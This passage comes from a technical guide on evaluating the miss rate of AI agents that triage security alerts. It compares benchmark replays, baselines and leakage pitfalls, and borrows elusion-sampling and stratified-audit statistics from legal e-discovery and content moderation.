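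Much of the improvement may come from the Strategist's instructions. They include a warning that a scanning or reconnaissance alert is often the only sign of an attack, and that finding no other evidence does not make the alert harmless. This advice is sensible, but it fits the test closely, because 223 of the 225 attack alerts were about scanning or reconnaissance. The researchers had also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days.

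The test's narrow mix of attacks also limits how far its figures apply elsewhere. Two activities, guessing the addresses of web pages and scanning WordPress sites for weaknesses, account for 220 of the attack alerts. AIDA missed all three alerts about scans for network services and one of the two about an attacker gaining administrator rights, but five alerts are too few for a conclusion. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA missed one of about 20 attack alerts, and the interval for that miss rate is 1% to 24%.

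All 225 alerts belong to a single attack campaign. Each of the five original agents escalated at least 67 of them, so none would have a miss if misses were counted by attack instead of by alert. Many of the alerts record requests that the web server rejected, and a team that doesn't consider failed attempts real problems would not count dismissing those alerts as misses.

The researchers ran each design only once per alert, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. The miss rate also depends heavily on the model. When five other models were tested with AIDA's design, their miss rates on the 54 attack alerts in the subset ranged from zero for Gemma4 31B, which raised 31 false alarms, to 91% for Llama 3.1 8B. The 40% to 70% miss rate is therefore a poor estimate for a current agent. The behavior behind those misses is easier to apply to other agents, since any team can check whether its own agent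 dismisses alerts after empty searches.

### Why a replay needs a trivial baseline

Two of Wazuh's detection rules, one for rejected web requests and one for repeated rejections from the same source, raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed five attack alerts, or 2.2%, and raised no false alarms. AIDA missed seven and raised 12 false alarms.

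Such a script would be useless against other attacks, and nobody could have chosen the two rules without knowing the answers. But it shows that an agent can get a low miss rate on this test without much skill at investigation. It also makes the first five results look worse, because the agents missed alerts that a crude rule would have caught.

A baseline can also show that a method adds nothing. In the ranking test described earlier, from *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a small security model put 6.0% of the attack-linked groups in front of an analyst, while a simple count of alerts put 42.4% there. Larger models, including one with 800 billion parameters, reached only about 8%.

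The thin data that the model received does not explain the 6.0%, because the simple count used even less information and found seven times as many attack groups. However, counting favors noisy attacks, such as scans, and would rank a quiet theft of data near the bottom.

A replay report should therefore include at least two baselines that forward as many items as the agent does. One picks items at random. In the running example, 10,000 random items would contain about 50 of the 500 real problems, while the agent's 10,000 contain 400. The other uses whatever simple rule the team already has, such as the severity label or the alert type. If the agent can't beat that rule on the same cases, the team has no reason to prefer the agent.

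### Why another test found 2.9%

On *SIR-Bench*, published in April 2026, an agent missed 14 of 475 true cases (2.9%). Amazon Web Services built both the test and the agent. The comparison below explains why this figure and the 40.4% don't show that one agent is 14 times as good as the other.

| | Direct-Prompt on ALERT-BENCH | AIDA on ALERT-BENCH | Amazon's agent on SIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
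| Base rate | 18% | 18% | 60% |
| Miss rate | 40.4% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Share of harmless items passed on | 0.1% | 1.2% | 26.6% |
| Share of all items passed on | 10.8% | 18.4% | 68.8% |
| Wrong-dismissal rate | 8.2% | 0.7% | 5.6% |

The tests differ first in how hard it is to find the relevant evidence. An ALERT-BENCH alert may record one rejected web request, and the agent has to find the related activity in four days of logs. For SIR-Bench, Amazon's engineers set up a cloud environment for each case and carried out a whole attack in it, such as stealing credentials and then copying data, so the agent has much more to find. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, the search is easier still because the agent receives a file with the relevant network traffic.

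The choice of cases also affects the result. Amazon started from 129 patterns in past incidents and used a language model to generate variations. Its engineers rejected about 15% of the variations because the events were unrealistic or left too little evidence. Rejecting them is reasonable in a test of investigation skills, but a real queue contains attacks that leave little evidence, and an agent is probably most likely to miss those. The usual interval of 1.8% to 4.9% is also too narrow because many cases are variations on the same incident.

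Amazon's agent escalated cases far more readily, including more than a quarter of the harmless ones. At that rate, the running example would have about 26,500 false alarms a month instead of 9,600. But the harmless cases in SIR-Bench were designed to resemble attacks, whereas many of those in ALERT-BENCH are ordinary mail logins, so the agent might raise fewer false alarms in a normal queue.

Real attacks also made up a larger share of the cases in Amazon's test (60%) than in AIDA's (18%). This is the main reason Amazon's agent was wrong in 5.6% of its dismissals and AIDA in 0.7%, even though the two agents missed nearly the same share of real attacks.

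Results by type are more useful to a team than the overall figure. Amazon's agent missed one of 135 attacks that involved password guessing but six of 100 that exploited faulty settings. An organization that mostly faces attacks on faulty settings should expect a miss rate closer to 6% than to the overall 2.9%, even if everything else about the test matched its own queue.

### Old labels contain the old reviewers' misses

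Few teams can stage hundreds of attacks, so most will replay cases from their own archive and treat the old reviewers' verdicts as the correct answers. But those reviewers missed problems too, and the archive lists each problem they missed as harmless.

Suppose that human reviewers had recognized 425 of the running example's 500 real problems. The agent misses 100 of the 500. If 60 of those are among the 75 problems that the reviewers missed, only the other 40 count as misses in the replay. The agent's measured miss rate is then 40 out of 425, or 9.4%, when its true rate is 20%. The agent also catches 15 problems that the reviewers missed, and these count as false alarms in the replay.

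The size of the error depends on whether the agent and the reviewers miss the same problems. If their misses were independent, the agent would dismiss about 85 of the 425 known problems, and the measured rate of 20% would be correct. But an agent that learned from the reviewers' decisions, or that sees the same incomplete logs, will tend to miss the same problems they did. A second review of a sample of items that both the reviewers and the agent dismissed can show how large the overlap is. A later section covers how to correct for cases that nobody checked.

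Elastic has described an agent that learns in this way. Before the agent judges an alert, the system looks up how analysts closed alerts from the same detection rule over the past 30 days. According to the prompt, the analysts' chosen result "should be seen as the truth". So if analysts have been wrongly closing one kind of attack as harmless, the agent receives their mistake as a precedent.

Elastic reports that this and other added context raised the accuracy of the agent's verdicts from 60% to 92%. It calculates accuracy by comparing the agent's verdict with the analyst's closing reason, so the 92% measures agreement between the two, and a mistake that both make counts as a correct verdict. The analysts also see the agent's verdict first and can accept it with one click, which may lead some of them to defer to it. Even so, the added context may well have made the agent better.

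### Past verdicts can leak through case lookups

Letting the agent look up past cases can also distort a replay, because the agent may find verdicts that came after the alert it is judging. For example, suppose an attack raised three alerts on March 3 and an analyst confirmed all three as malicious on March 4. When the first alert is replayed, the agent searches for similar cases and finds the confirmed verdicts on the other two, which a live agent on March 3 could not have seen. The replay then counts the alert as caught, although the live agent might have dismissed it.

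The team has to filter the case history by the time when someone recorded the verdict. Filtering by the date of the alert would not help, since all three alerts have the same date. The team also has to remove later comments, and any detection rules or lists of blocked addresses that it added because of the attack. A useful test is to rerun the replay with the case history switched off. If the miss rate jumps, the team should read the affected cases to find out whether the agent lost legitimate context or a leaked answer.

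Mistakes in preparing the data can spoil a replay without causing an error message. Elastic uses two sets of test alerts, each with its own answer key, and warns that mixing them makes both keys meaningless. Its test program therefore prints the number of alerts and waits for a person to approve the data before sending anything to a model.

### The model may remember the answer

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes how a model tested on past events can recall the outcome from its training data instead of working it out. Even perfect control over the tools does not prevent this. The recording behind ALERT-BENCH has been public since 2022, well before GPT-4.1 came out. Memory clearly did not stop some agents from missing 40% or more, but it could have helped them with some of the alerts they caught.

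Private alerts are less likely to be in the training data, but that data may still include a public report, written after the incident, that names the attacker's web addresses or malware. The model would then recognize evidence that meant nothing to anyone at the time of the incident.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* describes precautions taken with investigation exercises from public training sites. The researchers reworded the descriptions, removed the names of companies and users, and gave files neutral names, so that "steal.pcap" became "capture.pcap". They also tested the models on exercises published after the models' training data ended.

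Comparing miss rates on cases from before and after a model's training cutoff can wrongly suggest that the model memorized answers. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) show that four leading models appeared to fail this check even on questions whose answers all became known after the models' training ended. Models know more about the period close to the end of their training, and this legitimate advantage affects scores in the same way as a leak. Zhang and Stadie prove that past scores alone cannot distinguish the two, and they recommend a matched set of questions known to be free of leaks. In a security queue, that set could consist of newly staged attacks that resemble the old ones in type and difficulty but use new names and addresses.

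### New kinds of problem are missing

An archive contains only the kinds of problem that somebody once recognized. Canale tested detection of unfamiliar kinds by excluding some attack types when tuning the detection rules. The complete pipeline detected 113 of 128 attacks of the familiar types (88%), but only 14 of 81 attacks of the excluded types (17%). Most of that gap arose because rules written for known attacks raised no alert, so the missed attacks never reached the language model.

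The gap also appeared in triage. Canale trained a small model on labeled alerts that left out ten of the attack types. The model wrongly closed 11% of attack alerts of the types it had seen and 36% of those it had not. A second round of the same training cut these rates to 2% and 13%, while all six attempts at further training with reinforcement learning raised both. In some of those attempts, a replay limited to familiar types would have missed most of the damage. In the worst attempt, the model closed 86% of the unfamiliar attack alerts.

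A team can copy this test by choosing one type of problem and keeping every case of it away from the engineers who tune the agent. The team replays those cases only after the design is final. Somebody had already recognized the held-out type of problem, so the agent's miss rate on a new kind of attack could be higher.

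## Auditing a random sample of dismissed items

In an audit, a reviewer takes a random sample of the items the agent has dismissed and judges each one afresh. Unlike a replay, an audit tests the dismissals the agent is making now, and the sample can include kinds of problem that nobody has seen before. But missed problems are usually so rare among dismissals that a sample of ordinary size contains at most one or two.

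### The elusion test in legal document review

In US lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents that the other has a right to see. A large company may hold millions of documents, so its lawyers use keywords or software to pick out the likely ones and set aside the rest, which they call the "null set" or "discard pile". The elusion test estimates this pile's wrong-dismissal rate, or elusion, from a random sample. Herbert Roitblat, who published a formula for the sample size in 2007, discusses the test in e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012).

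The same procedure works for an agent's dismissals:

1. List every dismissal in the period, including merged items, items closed by default and items that a filter removed.
2. Draw the sample with a random number generator, so that every dismissal has the same chance of selection.
3. Have a reviewer judge each sampled item by the written definition of a real problem, without seeing the agent's verdict.
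4. Divide the misses found by the sample size to estimate the wrong-dismissal rate, and multiply that rate by the number of dismissals to estimate the missed problems.
5. Calculate how high the true number could be, given the size of the sample.
6. Act on the missed problems and check what they have in common.

US courts have required such samples for years. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a dispute over the price of a drug for infant seizures, the two sides had agreed to search millions of documents by keyword. The plaintiffs also wanted a random sample of the documents that matched no keyword. The defendants objected to the cost but offered no evidence of it. Judge Iain Johnston ordered the sample. He reasoned that every search misses some relevant documents and that sampling is the way to learn how many. The defendants had to hand over any relevant documents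 in the sample, and the two sides would then discuss whether to search further. Johnston required only a reasonable inquiry at a cost in proportion to the case, not a perfect one.

### What an audit of 1,000 dismissals can show

In the running example, 100 of the agent's 90,000 dismissals are missed problems. A random sample of 1,000 dismissals will contain 1.1 of them on average (1,000 × 100 ÷ 90,000). The chance that it contains none is

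(1 − 100/90,000)^1,000 = 0.33

So about a third of such audits would find nothing wrong, although the agent misses one real problem in five.

An audit that finds nothing still limits how bad the agent can be. Let n be the sample size and p the true wrong-dismissal rate. The highest rate reasonably compatible with finding no misses is the one at which that result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

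Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

If an audit of n randomly sampled dismissals finds no real problems, the 95% upper confidence bound on the wrong-dismissal rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 1,000, the bound is 0.3%, which for 90,000 dismissals means up to 270 missed problems. The agent reported 400 real problems, so its recall could be as low as 400 ÷ 670, or about 60%.

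Some calculators give 3.7/n instead, because they compute a two-sided interval with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) gives a limit of 0.23% when a sample of 1,600 contains no relevant documents, while the rule of three gives 0.19%. Either convention is acceptable, but an audit report should say which one it uses.

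When the audit does find misses, the team can use the exact bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If a sample of n dismissals contains k misses, the upper bound is the miss rate at which an audit would have a 5% chance of finding k or fewer. The spreadsheet formula is BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k). The table applies this formula to an audit of 1,000 dismissals in the running example.

| Misses found | Chance of this result | Estimated missed problems | Upper bound | Estimated recall | Recall could be as low as |
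|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | 270 | 100% | 60% |
| 1 | 37% | 90 | 430 | 82% | 48% |
| 2 | 20% | 180 | 570 | 69% | 41% |
| 3 | 8% | 270 | 700 | 60% | 36% |

The true recall is 80% in every row. One more or one fewer miss in the sample changes the estimate by 9 to 18 percentage points, so a manager comparing two monthly audits of this size could easily see an improvement or decline that had not happened.

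### How many dismissals to audit

The precision of an audit depends mainly on the number of misses it finds. When misses are rare, the number in a random sample has a standard deviation of about the square root of its expected value. If the expected number is k, the relative standard error is therefore about √k ÷ k, or 1/√k. For a relative standard error of 20%, k has to be 25. In the running example, one dismissal in 900 is a miss, so auditors would have to review about 22,500 dismissed items to find 25 misses.

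This formula slightly overestimates how much review is needed because it ignores the share of dismissals the reviewer has already read. Multiplying the standard error by √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of dismissals reviewed and N is the total number of dismissals, corrects for this.

| Relative standard error | Misses needed | Items to audit | Items after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3,600 | 3,500 |
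| 30% | 11 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 20% | 25 | 22,500 | 18,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 90,000 | 45,000 |

At ten minutes an item, auditing 22,500 items would take 3,750 hours, a quarter of the time the agent saves. If the audit found exactly 25 misses, the two-sided exact interval would run from about 65 to 148 missed problems, and recall would be between 73% and 86%.

A team could spread the work over a year by auditing about 1,900 dismissals a month and pooling the results. The pooled figure is an average, so it would hide a rise in misses halfway through the year, and it would combine results from two different agents if the team changed the model or the prompt. Sampling more heavily where misses are more likely can also reduce the work.

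Many legal teams instead use a fixed sample of about 2,400 documents. This number comes from the formula for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, the standard that Johnston accepted:

n = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02² = 2,401

Grossman and Cormack warn that this margin is 2% of the whole pile, though lawyers often misread it as 2% of the relevant documents. In the running example, two percentage points of 90,000 dismissals is 1,800 items, more than three times the number of real problems in the entire queue. The actual uncertainty is smaller, but still large. An audit of 2,400 dismissals would find about three misses. If it found exactly three, the two-sided interval would run from 23 to 329 missed problems, and recall could be from 55% to 95%.

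EDRM's industry guide, *Application of Sampling to E-Discovery Search Result Evaluation*, understates the uncertainty in one of its estimates. In its example, a reviewer samples 2,488 of 995,000 documents and finds four relevant ones, so the best estimate for the whole pile is 1,600. The guide gives a 95% range of 1,520 to 1,680, which is 5% on either side. With only four relevant documents in the sample, the exact interval is much wider, about 440 to 4,100.

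### From the wrong-dismissal rate to recall

To convert the audit's result into recall, the team also needs the number of real problems that the agent passed on:

recall = real problems passed on ÷ (real problems passed on + dismissals × wrong-dismissal rate)

The same audit result can therefore come from a good search or a poor one. Lilith Bat-Leah's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, written for legal-review specialists at ACEDS, compares two searches that each leave 100,000 documents unread. In both, a sample of 383 unread documents contains five relevant ones, so the unread pile probably contains between 400 and 3,000. Recall is between 91% and 99% for a search that found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% for one that found only 4,000.

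Bat-Leah recommends working backwards from the lowest acceptable recall. In the running example, a team that wants to show at least 70% recall can tolerate 171 missed problems (400 ÷ 0.7 − 400), or 0.19% of dismissals. An audit of 9,000 dismissals would put the exact upper bound below that rate if it found no more than ten misses. The agent's true recall is 80%, so the audit would find ten misses on average, and the agent would pass only about 60% of the time. An agent closer to the 70% limit would need a larger audit.

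A low rate can prove little, as a 2023 patent case shows. Deal Genius, a retailer accused of withholding emails, sampled 2,397 documents that its searches had set aside and found two relevant ones. Favro, the special master in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (an outside expert appointed to settle the dispute), calculated an elusion of 0.08% and, from that, about 530 relevant documents in a pile of 662,502. The exact interval around that estimate is very wide, from roughly 70 to 2,000 documents.

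Whether 530 is a lot depends on how many documents Deal Genius had already handed over. Its latest search had yielded 54, which would put recall at about 9%. If we also count the 2,000 or more documents it had produced late in response to these and earlier searches, recall is about 80%.

Favro ordered Deal Genius to review more documents, partly because the random sample had contained none of the 28 relevant documents that a new keyword search found in the pile. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the sample, but a sample of 2,397 from the roughly 590,000 documents then in the pile would miss all 28 about nine times out of ten. Random samples are good for estimating how many problems are in a pile but poor at finding particular ones. Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend also running targeted searches of the discarded documents, especially when relevant documents are rare and reviewers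 can guess what the missing ones look like.

### Problems lost before or after the agent's decision

An agent can send a real problem to an analyst who then wrongly closes it. An audit of the agent's dismissals can't detect this error, so it may overstate the recall of the whole process.

In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, the legal-data specialist Douglas Forrest uses a hypothetical review of five million documents to illustrate the problem.

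| Pile | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Software left unread | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

A team that sampled only the unread pile would calculate recall as 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three piles gives 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

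Forrest's example is extreme because its reviewers were wrong about 40% of the documents they rejected. But Forrest also cites a 2024 comparison on 169,000 real documents, where sampling only the unread pile overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in several tests. In one test, recall appeared to be 94%, but sampling every pile gave an estimate of 65%.

Grossman and Cormack propose a standard design. The team draws 400 documents from those marked relevant, 400 from those that reviewers rejected and 1,600 from those that the software excluded. If a keyword search removed documents before the software processed them, the team draws another 1,600 from those. It shuffles all the samples together and gives them to an expert who can't tell which pile each document came from. The team then scales up each pile's result to the size of the pile, as in the table.

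Alerts in a security queue could fall into four similar piles: those that analysts confirmed, those that analysts closed, those that the agent dismissed and those that a filter removed. Losses compound across the stages, so if the filter, the agent and the analysts each keep 85% of the real problems that reach them, the whole process catches only 61% (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85).

Courts have disagreed about how much of this to require. In a 2025 case over insulin prices, Express Scripts, a company that manages drug benefits, wanted to exclude documents that had gone through quality control from its validation sample. According to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute* (2025), Judge Singh feared that this would make the recall figures "opaque and potentially unreliable" and ordered samples from the full set of documents. EDRM's *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (2026)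 describes a case in which both sides accepted a sample of the documents that reviewers had marked irrelevant, but the court refused to add samples of the relevant ones and of those excluded before review.

Judges may also let a company keep its results to itself. When LinkedIn used a generative AI tool to choose documents for a lawsuit, the plaintiffs asked for the tool's elusion estimates and error rates. The court denied the request because they had not pointed to a specific deficiency, according to New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026). LinkedIn had, however, checked the tool by having people review samples from each category of its verdicts (DLA Piper, 2026).

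### Calculating an interval for recall

When a team samples both the items an agent forwards and those it dismisses, it calculates recall from two uncertain estimates. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, tested nine ways of calculating a confidence interval for recall.

The recall estimate tends to be too high, because finding too few misses in a sample raises it more than finding too many lowers it. In one of Webber's examples, a search has a true recall of 25%, but samples of 100 documents from each pile give an average estimate of 31%. In the running example, audits of 1,000 dismissals would put recall at 83% on average, three points too high. Webber also points out that a company that checks its own work and reports only the estimate has an incentive to use a small sample, which is less likely to contain a miss.

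The textbook interval, an estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, works badly here. If the sample of dismissals contains no misses, the formula gives a recall of 100% with no uncertainty. For one team in a 2009 research competition on legal search, it gave a recall range of 49% to 107%. In simulations of large legal reviews, textbook intervals meant to contain the true recall 95% of the time did so only 86% of the time.

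The method that Webber recommends reached 95% in the same simulations. It works as follows:

1. For each pile, count the real problems (r) in the sample of n items.
2. Model the number of real problems in the rest of the pile with a beta-binomial distribution, using the parameters r + 0.5 and n − r + 0.5. This distribution describes which totals are plausible, given the sample.
3. Draw a random total for each pile from its distribution, add the r problems already found, and calculate recall.
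4. Repeat this 40,000 times and sort the results. The interval runs from the value that 2.5% of the results fall below to the value that 2.5% exceed.

In the running example, analysts have already checked every item the agent passed on, so the 400 real problems found there are an exact count, and only the number missed among the dismissals needs a distribution. If an audit of 1,000 dismissals finds one miss, Webber's method gives a recall of 49% to 98%, and the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is 44% to 99%. The Clopper-Pearson interval is wider because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, while Webber's method aims for 95% on average. Clopper-Pearson is therefore the better choice for a team that must not overstate its agent's recall.

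If nobody has checked the items the agent passed on, the team has to split its sample between those items and the dismissed ones. Webber found that drawing about 20% of the sample from the retrieved documents and 80% from the rest gave nearly the narrowest interval in most of the cases tested. Even so, the recommended intervals averaged 28 percentage points wide in the simulated legal reviews. None of the methods allows for reviewers' mistakes, which can greatly distort the count when real problems are rare.

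### Testing whether recall is high enough

A team may only need to know whether its agent meets a minimum recall. Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* compares three ways to check this.

The direct way to estimate recall is to review random items from the whole queue until 400 real problems have been found, then count how many of them the agent forwarded. With 400, the estimate is accurate to within about five percentage points. The number of items to review is about 400 divided by the base rate, or 80,000 in the running example. This is far more than the 22,500 calculated earlier, partly because 400 is enough even for the worst case, a recall of 50%, and partly because Dimm doesn't assume that anyone has already checked the forwarded items.

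The cheapest way is an accept-on-zero test, in which the agent passes if a sample of its dismissals contains no misses at all. Suppose the minimum recall is 70% and the team accepts a 2.5% risk of passing an agent that falls short. If the agent dismisses nearly everything, a recall of 70% means a wrong-dismissal rate of about 0.3 times the base rate. The sample size is then

n = 3.7 ÷ (0.3 × base rate) ≈ 12 ÷ base rate

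In the running example, that is 2,400 items.

Dimm objects that most good agents would fail this test. An agent with 80% recall has less than one chance in ten of passing this test for 70% recall, and an agent needs about 94% recall to have an even chance. A team can't repeat the test until the agent passes, because each attempt gives an inadequate agent another chance to pass. A reviewer can also turn a failure into a pass by calling one borderline item harmless.

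Dimm's alternative is a test with up to five stages. The reviewer again judges random items from the whole queue, but stops as soon as the result is clear. The table shows the limits for separating agents above 75% recall from those below it.

| Real problems found so far | Agent fails if it passed on | Agent passes if it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 or fewer | 24 or more |
| 50 | 32 or fewer | 43 or more |
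| 100 | 69 or fewer | 82 or more |
| 200 | 145 or fewer | 156 or more |
| 400 | 300 or fewer | 301 or more |

If the count falls between the two limits, the reviewer continues to the next stage. Dimm chose the limits so that the risk of a wrong decision over all five stages is at most 2.5% for any agent whose recall is below 70% or above 80%. An agent with a recall between those values could pass or fail.

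The number of items the reviewer must judge depends on the agent's true recall. At 90% recall, the reviewer needs to find about 50 real problems on average, which means judging about 10,000 items at the running example's base rate. At 80% recall, the average is 183 real problems, or about 37,000 items. The team could reduce that to about 20,000 items by moving the dividing line from 75% to 70%, but it would then sometimes pass an agent whose recall is only slightly above 65%.

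## Sampling more heavily where misses are likelier

Most of the 22,500 reviews that a precise random audit needs would go to dismissals that were very unlikely to be wrong. A team that can tell roughly which dismissals are riskier can get more out of each review with stratified sampling. The team divides the dismissals into groups, called strata, and reviews a random sample from each, with heavier sampling in the riskier groups. It then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

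To form the groups, the team needs a second score for each dismissal. The score could come from another model or from warning signs, such as the empty searches that preceded many of the misses on ALERT-BENCH. It affects only which dismissals a reviewer sees, and the reviewer still decides which were misses. A poor score therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

### Weighting each miss by its chance of selection

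Suppose a second score marks 9,000 of the running example's 90,000 dismissals as suspicious, and these contain 80 of the 100 missed problems. The other 81,000 dismissals contain the remaining 20. A reviewer audits 400 suspicious dismissals and 600 of the rest.

Each suspicious dismissal has a chance of selection of 400 in 9,000, or 1 in 22.5. For the rest, the chance is 600 in 81,000, or 1 in 135. A miss found among the suspicious dismissals therefore counts as 22.5 misses, and a miss found among the rest counts as 135. In general,

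estimated missed problems = Σ yᵢ ÷ πᵢ

where the sum covers all audited dismissals, yᵢ is 1 if dismissal i was a miss and 0 if it wasn't, and πᵢ is its chance of selection. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952.

If the reviewer finds four misses among the suspicious dismissals and none among the rest, the estimate is 4 × 22.5, or 90 missed problems. If the reviewer finds three among the suspicious dismissals and one among the rest, the estimate is 3 × 22.5 + 135, or about 203. These estimates are right on average because each miss is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. A missed problem with a 1 in 135 chance is selected in one audit out of 135 on average and counts as 135 when it is, so it adds an average of one to the estimate.

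Leaving out the weights can make the estimate far too high. If the reviewer audited 500 dismissals from each group, the sample would contain 4.6 misses on average. Someone who treated it as a simple random sample of 1,000 dismissals would estimate 411 missed problems, four times the true number.

Every dismissal needs a nonzero chance of being sampled, because weighting can't correct for dismissals that could never be sampled. The same requirement applies to dismissals that have no score, for example because the scoring model failed. These can be sampled as a separate group.

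### Dividing 1,000 audits between the groups

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true number. For a stratified audit it is

√( Σ Nₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ) ÷ nₕ )

where group h contains Nₕ dismissals, pₕ is the share of them that are misses, and nₕ is the number audited. The best split makes nₕ proportional to Nₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). When misses are rare, this means sampling each group in proportion to the square root of its miss frequency. Misses are 36 times as frequent among the suspicious dismissals as among the rest, so the reviewer should sample the suspicious ones six times as heavily. With 1,000 audits, that means about 400 suspicious dismissals and 600 others.

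| Suspicious audited | Rest audited | Standard error (missed problems) | Chance of finding no miss in the rest | Upper bound for the rest if none is found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 95 | 80% | 270 |
| 400 | 600 | 67 | 86% | 400 |
| 700 | 300 | 80 | 93% | 800 |
| 900 | 100 | 130 | 98% | 2,400 |

A simple random audit of 1,000 reviews has a standard error of about 95 missed problems, and so does a stratified audit that samples both groups at the same rate. The best split lowers it to 67, which a simple audit would need about 2,000 reviews to match. That is still large when the true number is 100. Most of the remaining error comes from the 20 misses among the rest, because each one the audit catches adds 135 to the estimate.

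The gain also depends on how well the score predicts misses. If misses were equally common in both groups, the 400–600 split would have a standard error of 111, somewhat higher than that of a simple audit.

### Too few audits among the ordinary dismissals

Spending nearly all the audits where a team expects to find misses can make its estimate look more precise than it is. With 900 audits of suspicious dismissals and 100 of the rest, the reviewer would find about eight misses, probably all in the suspicious group. Each represents ten misses, so the estimate would be 80. If the team put the rates from its own sample into the formula above, it would calculate a standard error of only 28, because a group with no observed misses adds nothing to the calculated error.

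The true standard error is 130. About one such audit in 41 catches a miss among the rest. That miss counts as 810 and raises the estimate to around 890. Nothing in the other 40 audits reveals the problem.

The exact upper bound is a better measure of the risk. If the team audits 100 of the 81,000 ordinary dismissals and finds no real problems, the wrong-dismissal rate there could still be almost 3%, or about 2,400 missed problems. Even if the team knew that the suspicious group contained exactly 80 missed problems, the agent's recall could be as low as 400 ÷ 2,880, or 14%.

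The misses in the ordinary group are those that neither the agent nor the second score flagged, and they may well include new kinds of attack. A team should therefore set a minimum number of audits for that group, based on the upper bound on misses it can accept. Lowering that bound to 270 takes about 900 audits of the group, however well the score works. The team can then add audits of suspicious dismissals to make the estimate more precise and to find misses it can act on.

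### How Sophos audits its automatic closures

AACT provides a rare example of a stratified audit in a live security queue. Turcotte and colleagues built the system at Sophos to predict which alerts analysts would investigate, based mainly on how analysts treated similar alerts over the past day, week and month. If the predicted probability of an investigation is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert before any analyst sees it. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, or 1.9 million.

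Sophos sends analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed, and they process them as usual. The sample shows how often AACT is wrong. It also supplies training data for later versions. Sophos excludes the alerts that AACT closed from that data, so that the system doesn't learn from its own verdicts. Without the sample, the data would contain few alerts of the kind that AACT usually closes.

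Each stratum is an alert category, such as a particular detection rule, and gets an equal share of the sample. This ensures that rare categories appear, but it is an inefficient way to estimate the number of misses. A six-month data set of 1.2 million Sophos alerts had 4,002 categories, 2,246 of which made up 99.8% of the alerts. With equal shares, 44% of the reviews would have gone to the remaining 0.2% of alerts. The few reviews of common categories would then need very large weights.

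### Two readings of a 1.36% false negative rate

Turcotte and colleagues report a false negative rate of 1.36% from this sample. They don't state the denominator, the sample size or an interval, or whether they weighted the categories by size. If they didn't weight them, the figure could be too high or too low, depending on whether the errors were concentrated in rare or common categories.

Even if the weighting was right, the rate could be a share of either the 1.9 million closed alerts or the alerts that deserved an investigation. Analysts investigated 13.5% of the alerts in the six-month data set, and the same share of 3.1 million alerts would put the second total at about 417,000.

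| | 1.36% of closed alerts | 1.36% of alerts that deserved investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong closures in six months | 25,700 | 5,700 |
| Wrong-dismissal rate | 1.36% | 0.3% |
| Miss rate | about 6% | 1.36% |

The term "false negative rate" supports the lower count of 5,700 wrong closures, because Turcotte and colleagues use it to mean the miss rate (one minus recall) when they compare AACT with other systems on a public data set. But a sample of would-be closures directly measures the wrong-dismissal rate, and they describe no step that converts it into a miss rate. They also say that the rate amounts to less than one wrong closure per customer per week. That would be true of 5,700 wrong closures if Sophos had more than about 220 customers on the system, and of 25,700 if it had more than about 990, but they don't give the number of customers. The higher figure is therefore the safer one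 to plan with.

Both counts are of alerts. The number of missed attacks should be much smaller, because AACT passed on other alerts from all but two of the missed events. Analysts' labeling mistakes caused both exceptions. However, these two cases include only misses that somebody discovered, and nobody reviewed most of the 1.9 million closures, so the true number could be higher. If both cases came from the sample, and the sample covered 1% of closures, they would represent roughly 200 missed attacks.

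### Sampling views instead of posts

For years, large content platforms have published estimates of what their moderation misses. They sample from everything users see, so their estimates include problems that nobody reported and no filter flagged. An audit of dismissals cannot cover these problems because they never entered a review queue.

The sampling unit is usually a view. Meta's *Prevalence* defines the measure as

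prevalence = estimated views of violating content ÷ estimated views of all content

Reviewers judge the content behind each sampled view, so a post with a million views is a thousand times as likely to enter the sample as one with a thousand. Meta chose this measure to reflect how much violating content affects people, since a post may reach millions or nobody. For some types of violation, Meta samples more heavily where violations are more likely, for example in Groups rather than the main feed. When a type is too rare to estimate precisely, Meta publishes only an upper limit.

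YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. It excludes spam and livestreams, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*. The figures below come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) and Google's *Views*.

| Platform and type of violation | Quarter | Share of views |
|---|---|---|
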